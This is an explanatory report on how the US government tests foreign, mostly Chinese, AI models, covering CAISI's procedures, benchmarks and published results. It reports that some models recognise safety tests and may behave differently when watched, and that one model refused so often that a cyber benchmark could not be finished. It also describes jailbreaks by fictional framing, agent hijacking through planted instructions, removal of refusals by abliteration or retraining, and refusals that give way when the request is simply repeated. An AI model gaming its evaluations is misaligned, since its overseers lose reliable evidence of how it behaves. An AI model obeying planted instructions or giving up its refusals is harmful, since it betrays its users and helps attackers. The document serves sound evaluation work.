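# How the US government can monitor and assess foreign frontier AI models

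## What does the US government want to know about foreign AI models, and who is responsible for finding out?

Several US government agencies test, track and report on advanced AI models built by foreign companies. They want to know how capable the models are, whether they are safe to use and how far they have spread. Most of these models come from China, and anyone can download them. A small testing centre at the Commerce Department, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the main responsibility for this work. It has no power to make American or foreign developers cooperate.

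### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. One example from the spring of 2026 was Claude Mythos, made by the US company Anthropic. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding serious software flaws.

Developers distribute models in two main ways. With an API (application programming interface), users send requests over the internet to a model on someone else's servers, usually the developer's. The developer sees the requests and can change the model or cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and anyone can download, run and modify them. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, is open-weight.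 A hospital can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines without sending patient records to China. But nobody can take a copy back from a criminal or see what he does with it.

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that it declines when a user asks, for example, how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Others are filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and may also be able to remove the trained refusals. Daniel Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that further training can strip even strong refusals at minimal cost.

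A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user might ask for a scene in a novel in which a chemist talks an apprentice through making a nerve agent. An AI agent is a model that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by reading mail, browsing or running code. Agent hijacking is an attack on the user, in which someone else gets the user's agent to follow their instructions. For example, an agent sorting an inbox might open a message and follow a hidden instruction to forward the last fifty emails to an outside address.

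### Four things to find out

The obvious question about a foreign model is what it can do, especially whether it can help someone break into computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons. Analysts often answer by estimating how many months it is behind the best American model. Remler objects that this kind of ranking doesn't show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If a Chinese model can run a cyberattack from start to finish without a human expert, it threatens American companies no matter how good American models are.

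That is mostly right, but the gap between American and foreign models matters more than it suggests. A better American model has some value to defenders, and the size of the gap helps officials judge whether US controls on chip exports are slowing Chinese developers. The government therefore has reason to measure both what foreign models can do and how they compare with American ones.

The government also wants to know how easily people can misuse a model or attack its users. Evaluators can measure how often jailbreaks succeed and how often an agent follows planted instructions, which is known as hijacking. When the weights are public, a refusal rate describes only the model as the developer released it, and a determined attacker will retrain it. Weakness to hijacking still harms honest users, including those who run the model on their own machines and think that is safe.

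Hidden or political behaviour is harder to identify. Some political slant in Chinese models comes from complying with the law. Remler cites rules from 2022 and 2023 that require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". This slant can show up in ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might normally write sound code but leave a security flaw when a file contains the name of a certain defence contractor.

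Finally, the government wants to know who uses a model, because a modest flaw in a model that thousands of companies have built into their products matters more to the country than a dangerous flaw in one that nobody runs. Remler reports that the three most-used models in early 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform popular with start-ups, were all Chinese. He also cites procurement records showing that China's military is increasingly turning to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Sources like these miss an unknown share of use, because a downloaded copy can run without sending usage data to anyone.

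### Why the subject is mostly China

Remler identifies seven Chinese developers whose models deserve the closest scrutiny. (His executive summary lists Baidu in place of ByteDance; the body of the report, where he explains the selection, has ByteDance.)

| Developer | Models or products | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Social media |
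| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4 | Research lab of a hedge fund |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | AI company with a Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Private company that grew out of Tsinghua University |
| Tencent | Yuanbao | Messaging and games |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Also from Tsinghua; earns much of its revenue from state-owned firms |

He estimates that Chinese systems have trailed the US frontier by roughly 3 to 12 months over the past two years. He attributes much of their ability to keep up to adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one without its developer's permission. Low prices make this lag matter less to buyers. Chinese models on OpenRouter cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as their American peers, and a company that downloads the weights pays the developer nothing under the usual permissive licences.

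The other reason is political. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer has no legal grounds to refuse the security services. Remler draws strong conclusions from this and treats the party-state as the source of the most serious risks. He concedes that some of the danger has nothing to do with China, because any capable model with weak safeguards can help a criminal. He also considers the objection that running a Chinese model locally removes the acute risks, since no data flows to China and the developer can't tamper with an API. He replies that the political slant, the vulnerability to hijacking and the growing dependence on Chinese suppliers all remain. The list is fair, but these harms are slower and more diffuse than espionage, so a government that wants to rank the risks needs to know how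 each model is being run as well as where it came from.

The foreign models that have drawn scrutiny in Washington are Chinese, though other countries occasionally come up. In an interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as competitors with significant technical ability in AI.

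### How the job came to CAISI

The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a measurement and standards agency with no regulatory power over AI companies. The institute's task was to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks, and it focused mostly on American developers.

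Foreign models became a higher priority in January 2025, when DeepSeek released an assistant app that alarmed Washington. President Trump called it a "wake-up call". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June 2025, dropping the word "safety". He also shifted its emphasis to evaluating adversaries' AI systems, how widely people were adopting them, and any backdoors or other covert behaviour in them.

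In July 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, a list of policy instructions to federal agencies. According to Remler, it told them to evaluate frontier Chinese models for national security risks, enforce chip export controls more strictly, align allies' protective measures and build capacity to respond to AI incidents. It also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies would share intelligence about threats. Remler complained a year later that execution had lagged, noting that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026.

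On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order for now defines the new term by the existing statutory definition of AI, so it covers the same technology. The centre was renamed again that autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST still calls it CAISI in news items about earlier work.

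The current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, has six points that closely match the tasks set in June 2025. Two directly concern foreign models and together cover nearly everything in the four questions above. The centre is to lead assessments of what adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems are adopted and where the international competition stands. It is also to lead the search for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors. The remaining points concern voluntary standards, agreements with private developers, coordination with other agencies, and American interests in standard-setting abroad. The capability evaluations that the centre leads under its agreements with developers are unclassified, so much of the work is left to others.

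### What the other agencies do

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, warns American organisations about cyber threats. It can also issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. If an evaluation finds a weakness that puts users at risk, CISA is the natural agency to warn them.

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have secure facilities, large computers and staff with direct knowledge of nuclear weapons. They can ask a model questions that can't be used in unclassified tests. The Defense Department (the administration calls it the Department of War) knows what military planners would want from a model, and it includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in signals intelligence and code-breaking. The State Department handles relations with allies. The United States already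 belongs to a network of technical agencies from eleven governments that compare evaluation methods, though Remler points out that the network has no mandate to share intelligence or agree on restrictions.

The intelligence agencies can try to find out what a developer has not yet released, which chips it used for training, and who in the Chinese state is using its models. Tests of a finished model will not reveal any of this. Officials from several agencies already test models together through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security.

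### American developers give early access, foreign ones don't

The government can start testing American companies' models before they are public. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed with the AI Safety Institute in 2024. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure the underlying capability without having to get around refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

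All of this is voluntary, and outsiders know little about the tests. Devin Lynch, formerly of the White House's cyber office, wrote that CAISI would have to publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with. NIST's press release on the agreements later disappeared from its website, according to an editor's note in Cybersecurity Dive.

A month later the White House added a second route, aimed at cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things:

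- A classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which ones count as a "covered frontier model".
- A voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

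The text expressly denies any authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The order neither includes nor excludes foreign models. It refers to "AI developers" and "AI models" without regard to nationality, so on a plain reading the NSA could download a Chinese model, run the classified benchmarks on it and designate it. The designation would have little effect, because it matters mainly within a framework that developers join voluntarily. To join, a Chinese company would have to give an unreleased model to American security agencies, and it is hard to imagine Beijing allowing that or Washington accepting the company as a trusted partner. In practice, the framework is for American developers. The government normally starts work on a Chinese model on the day of its release, using whatever the developer has chosen to publish.

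### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton as chair. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to report to the president (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The White House announced the Force without releasing the charter, but The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained a copy. The fullest summary of their reporting is in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays an account by Deutsche Welle. The topics it lists include biosecurity, threats to water, energy, finance and transport, standards for advanced models, and a possible legal duty on AI labs to report security breaches. It does not list foreign models, though the full text may say more, and "biosecurity" or "cybersecurity"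 could easily include a Chinese open-weight model. Still, the emphasis is on American labs, and a reporting duty in US law would provide little information about labs in Hangzhou or Beijing.

By mid-October, the Force had made public only a White House account of its first meeting. The members commissioned a risk study from the president's council of science advisers and did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They also set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. In the CNBC interview that followed, Clayton warned that people can put open-source models to "nefarious" use once they are released. He also oversees the intelligence agencies, so he is well placed to ask for more work on foreign models.

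Since 5 November 2026, the Justice Department has had its own task force, which is to work with Clayton's. It deals with foreign states and criminals who try to compromise American AI, which is a different problem from finding out what foreign AI can do.

### The options on the table

The fullest published list of what the government could do next is Remler's. He favours tougher measures too, such as tighter export controls, but argues that officials can't aim them well without better knowledge of the models. None of his six recommendations depends on help from a Chinese developer:

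1. The Commerce Department should publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.
2. CISA should issue alerts and advisories on Chinese AI systems, and set up the information-sharing centre from the AI Action Plan.
3. The Commerce Department should write security testing guidelines for US companies that host or distribute models from foreign adversaries.
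4. The Energy Department should run a classified programme at the national laboratories that tests Chinese models by attacking them and probing for dangerous uses.
5. The State Department should hold monthly meetings with a core group of allies to share information and coordinate action.
6. The Commerce Department should report on the state of China's AI industry every six months.

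## How can a government test a model whose developer does not cooperate?

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without the developer's cooperation. It downloads a copy, runs it on servers it controls and tests it on the same tasks as American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the fullest public account of the procedure. It is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release.

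### Setting the model up

CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and loaded them onto its own cloud servers. It did not query the model through Z.ai's API or any other hosting company, so Z.ai saw none of the test questions and CAISI knew exactly which weights it was testing.

CAISI then had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to test. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run but can make it slightly worse. GLM-5.2 comes in 16-bit (FP16) and 8-bit (FP8) versions. CAISI ran FP8 because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai serves that version to its own customers.

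CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings, such as how random the answers should be and how long the model should reason before answering. Such details can change the result. In mathematics, for example, scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

To check for mistakes, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. CAISI reproduced both scores, so the compression had probably done little harm and nothing basic was wrong with the setup. But both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they could easily miss a fault that appears only when the model uses software tools during a long task, as it does in most of the cyber tests.

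For those longer tasks, CAISI connects each model to the same simple program, which lets the model run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. On most of these benchmarks, each model also gets the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Output tokens count in full and input tokens count for much less, so a model can read a long file without using up its budget.

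### Why some tests are private

One of the cyber benchmarks is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on how far the attack gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

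ExploitBench is public, so its tasks can end up in a later model's training data, perhaps with their solutions. This problem, known as contamination, may let the model reproduce answers it could not have worked out. CAISI can't inspect Z.ai's training data to see whether this happened.

However, a government can write tasks that no developer has seen. In PortBench, a private benchmark, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and the result is then run against hidden tests. CAISI (2026) compared another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on public and private programming tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Opus 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, compared with 44% and 60% on PortBench.

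Contamination could explain this pattern, but PortBench may instead be harder or test a skill that DeepSeek neglected. Two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A cleaner test would compare old public tasks with new private ones of the same type and difficulty.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with one about eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those where DeepSeek did badly.

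However, outsiders can't check private tests for errors. Although CAISI emphasizes contamination, it has so far made limited use of private tests. Only one of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment, PortBench, was private. More are coming. In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the key was to use questions that models had never seen, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

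### Testing for hijacking and misuse

CAISI's hijacking test puts the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI gives the model an ordinary task and hides an attacker's instructions in the material. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in tests of earlier DeepSeek models, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details, all inside the simulation.

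The first round uses 31 attacks that anyone can find online, covering four malicious tasks and three hiding places. For each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI finds the attack that works best against the model on one set of scenarios, then measures its success rate on another. A real attacker would also experiment first. Using a separate set for the measurement keeps an attack that did well by chance from inflating the result.

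None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but this is limited evidence that the model is secure, because a developer can train a model to resist known attacks. CAISI therefore runs a second round with automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for new attacks suited to the model. CAISI measures how the success rate of the best attack rises as the program tries more candidates. This is harder for a developer to prepare for, but CAISI's version covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

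The test of cyber safeguards uses 30 requests for help with tasks such as sabotage or writing attack code. All of them state a malicious purpose, since defenders often need the same information as attackers. CAISI makes each request plainly and then with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. Another AI model judges whether the response fully complies. A separate score counts the relevant key terms in the response, because a jailbroken model can comply but give a useless answer. With only 30 requests, each one accounts for more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

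Few criminals would reveal malicious intent so openly in their requests. CAISI also gave the models ten ExploitBench tasks without any malicious framing and counted how many messages passed before each model refused to continue. GLM-5.2 had refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an exploit on these tasks.

A similar private test covers sensitive biology questions. It measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A detailed but wrong answer therefore counts against the safeguards, even though it might not help a terrorist.

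### Combining the scores

CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A task that even weak models solve gets a low difficulty rating, and a model that solves hard tasks gets a high ability score.

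The published scores use the same kind of scale as chess ratings, which *AGI-Elo* (2025) explains. If a model has ability $a$ and a task has difficulty $d$, the model's chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10, so an extra 200 points multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about 3.16.

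Suppose a model solves a certain task 30% of the time. Its odds of success are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A model 200 points better has roughly triple those odds, about 1.36, which is a success rate of 1.36/2.36, or about 58%. The success rate itself roughly triples only on tasks that the weaker model almost never solves. Some press accounts have said that 200 points triple the success rate, which would give 90% here and more than 100% on any task that the weaker model already solves more than a third of the time.

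CAISI's published scores are 800 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. From these scores, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

With this method, models don't all have to take the same tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of one cyber benchmark and estimated the rest. But an estimate from fewer tasks is less certain, and the formula assumes that a single kind of ability explains all the results. CAISI chose this version of the formula because it is simple and predicts scores well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a private research group's index that also uses item response theory.

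*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries measuring four abilities instead of one, partly because some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI models. Separating abilities matters for security because a model could be mediocre overall but very good at hacking. CAISI therefore fits a separate scale for cyber tasks. Its overall score in the DeepSeek evaluation gave equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but an official worried about attacks on power stations would probably choose different weights.

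### The dispute over fairness

CAISI tends to report weaker results for Chinese models than their developers do. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the possibility of a political agenda and points to an index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm, on which the gap between the US and China has stayed roughly constant.

When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick added to doubts about its impartiality by announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since supported CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI used its own set of cyber tasks and, like CAISI, found the model comparable to Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so this check is not fully independent,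 but it makes a deliberately skewed result less likely.

A more specific complaint concerns safeguards. American companies run filters around their models, and CAISI switched these off for some tests and left them on for others:

| Test | American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Filters off | No filters |
| Hijacking and safeguards | Filters on, as for the public | No filters |

The refusals trained into the models stayed in place throughout. Even so, both choices seem to favour the American models, whose filters were off where they would have lowered scores and on where they would have raised them.

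CAISI tests capability without filters because it wants to measure the most a model can do, and refusals get in the way. This is a good reason. SaferAI, a non-profit, could not finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A score from such a test would be almost useless as a measure of skill. GLM-5.2 had no filters either, so the comparison is even.

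Readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from CAISI's chart, because the public can't use the unfiltered American models. A criminal choosing between GLM-5.2 and a filtered American model may well find the Chinese one more useful, even if the American one is months ahead on the chart.

The safeguard tests are harder to defend as a comparison between developers. CAISI says it tested American models as the public gets them, and Chinese models as they would run on a user's own servers. This is the right comparison for a US company that plans to download GLM-5.2, but it is less useful for someone who uses the model through Z.ai's service, where Z.ai may add its own filters. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

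The results also do not show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less than Anthropic did, because they reflect the effects of both training and filters. CAISI could separate the two by repeating the safeguard tests on American models with the filters off. This should not be difficult, since CAISI already has access to such versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it would answer much of the complaint.

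### Scores can be too low

A test shows how a model performed under particular conditions, and someone else may get better performance from it. Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation. UK AISI says its own setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI runs every model with the same simple agent program, which makes the comparison more even but can also underestimate what a model could do for an attacker, who will use whatever program works best.

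The software around a model can greatly affect its test results. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep had AI systems look for a common type of software flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two setups built on Anthropic's coding tool. Semgrep's own system, which used a workflow designed for the task, scored between 53% and 61%. The systems also used different models, so the software doesn't explain the whole difference.

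Refusals can also hide a model's ability. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, but that asking again was enough to get past the refusals. An evaluator who recorded the first refusal as a failure would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

A government worried about misuse is safest treating a capability score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless, particularly if the tester spent only a few days testing it.

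### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Neo Research, a Singapore lab, gave Chinese models fictional scenarios in which someone threatens their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports test-awareness scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

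It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. If this holds generally, safety tests make models look safer than they are.

*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports much weaker effects. The researchers edited the reasoning of eight open-weight models, inserting or deleting passages about possibly being in a test. This made little difference overall on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral reasoning and political opinion, although a few models shifted moderately on particular tests. The experiment covered only suspicions that a model writes down, so it can't rule out an effect from unwritten ones.

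CAISI's hijacking and safeguard tests are probably the most vulnerable to a model recognizing that it is being tested. An office full of invented emails may look artificial to a capable model, which might then be more careful than usual. CAISI could run the same insertion and deletion experiment on its downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, though its assessment describes no such check.

### Models available only through a foreign API

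CAISI's procedure starts with downloading the model's weights, so it doesn't work when the developer hasn't released them. Testers can still send questions to the developer's API, but then the developer sees every question.

To test whether such a model would help a beginner grow a dangerous pathogen, CAISI would have to send its private questions to a Chinese company, which must assist state intelligence if asked. The company would learn what the US government tests for and perhaps which dangers it takes most seriously. It could also train its next model on the questions, which would ruin them as a private benchmark. Opening an account under another name might hide who was asking, but the company would still see the questions. CAISI could use only public questions, but the model might already have been trained on them.

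Testers also can't be sure which model is answering. The developer might switch to a compressed version, change the filters or update the model without telling anyone. If the developer recognised a government account, it could send that account's requests to a better-behaved model.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the statistical method behind CAISI's scale to 192 models and more than 5,000 safety questions. The method could predict a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions and detect when someone had changed a model. An agency could therefore ask a small set of harmless questions every few days and look for a shift in the answers. This would not catch a developer that had given the agency a special version from the start, but asking the same questions from several unconnected accounts might.

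UK AISI and CAISI had to test Kimi K3 without a normal download. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only a selection of cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", which they did not explain. They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than for other models.

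That gap closed when Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Other gaps may last longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model because of cybersecurity risk. The delay was reasonable and probably kept a useful tool from some criminals for a while, but it also meant that CAISI could not use its usual procedure at launch to test a model that its own developer considered risky.

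### Unreleased and modified models

CAISI has no early access to Chinese models, so it can evaluate only the models that Chinese labs have chosen to release. A lab may already be using a better model than the one it released.

Users can alter a model after its release, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes of GLM-5.2, so there can be any number of versions to test. Abliteration, for example, removes refusals by editing the weights directly. CAISI did not test any abliterated models, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

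The government can't test every altered copy of a model, but it could make and test a few of its own. For example, CAISI could remove the refusals from GLM-5.2, give it extra training on hacking, and rerun the cyber tests. The altered model would be closer to what a competent criminal could have after a few weeks of work, and comparing its score with the published one would show how much the published score understates the danger.

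## What have the published evaluations of Chinese models found?

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. The Chinese models trailed the best American ones in every evaluation, but they grew more capable, especially at hacking. The DeepSeek models of 2025 were very easy to hijack and jailbreak, but GLM-5.2 resisted both kinds of attack fairly well.

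| Model | Date | Capability | Security and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks | R1-0528 was 12 times likelier to follow planted instructions and answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak (US models: 8%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Modest gain over V3.1 | No hijacking or jailbreak results |
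| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Level with GPT-5, about eight months older | No hijacking or jailbreak results |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in cyber | No public attack hijacked it, but it never refused to build exploits |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | 32.2% on ExploitBench (top US models: 76.2%); step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack (US: 28.5) | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

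### The models of 2025

In the first evaluation, NIST compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss (an open-weight model) and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the most capable of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark.

The size of the lead depended on the subject. According to scores that CAISI published later that year, GPT-5 got 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and V3.1 got 89.0%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40.0%.

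The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The figures in the table are for R1-0528, the most secure of the three models. In an article for Just Security, CNAS (2026) adds that one of the DeepSeek models never refused when CAISI asked for help with cybercrime, such as hijacking webcams or running romance scams. Similar American models almost always refused.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month on eight capability benchmarks. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. The gain in cyber came entirely from CVE-Bench, which involves attacking known software flaws. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on that test, against 36.7% for V3.1, while the two models had the same score on Cybench. On one mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%.

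CAISI saw the release as a sign that more Chinese companies were reaching the top tier. That view has held up, since the five evaluations cover three developers and the lead among them has changed several times.

### Stronger models and better security in 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, mainly against GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79%) and on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking challenges (32% against 71%, though V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate). On CAISI's overall scale, V4 Pro scored 800, just above the small and cheap GPT-5.4 mini (749) and well below Opus 4.6 (999).

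GLM-5.2 did better two months later. CAISI found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and the best of them at hacking. It solved 39.3% of the challenges in CTF-Archive, behind Opus 4.8 (48.4%), Mythos Preview (65.6%) and GPT-5.5 (70.5%).

On PortBench, the private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about the same as V4 Pro. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on this uncontaminated test.

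GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of automated hijacking attacks than the other open-weight models that CAISI tested, but fewer than the American closed models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests even when jailbroken, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones.

The 2025 findings don't apply to every Chinese model. CNAS wrote in August 2026 that Chinese safeguards were "consistently weak", which fairly describes R1-0528 but not GLM-5.2. An American company choosing a model to sort its email should look at the results for each model it is considering, because the developer's nationality is a poor guide to how easily someone can hijack the model.

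The improvement does less to stop criminals, who can download the model and remove its refusals. It's also unclear how much better GLM-5.2 is than R1-0528, since CAISI did not publish results for both on the same security test.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated break-in

Kimi K3 looked close to the American frontier when Moonshot released it in July 2026. In Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Vals AI, an independent evaluator, ranked K3 second overall, behind Fable 5, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026).

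K3 was much weaker at hacking. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because American models often refuse to write exploits, so a developer training on their answers would collect few good examples. However, nobody has shown that this happened with K3.

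The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated attack was easier than a real one in some ways: it had a route to the target built in deliberately, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

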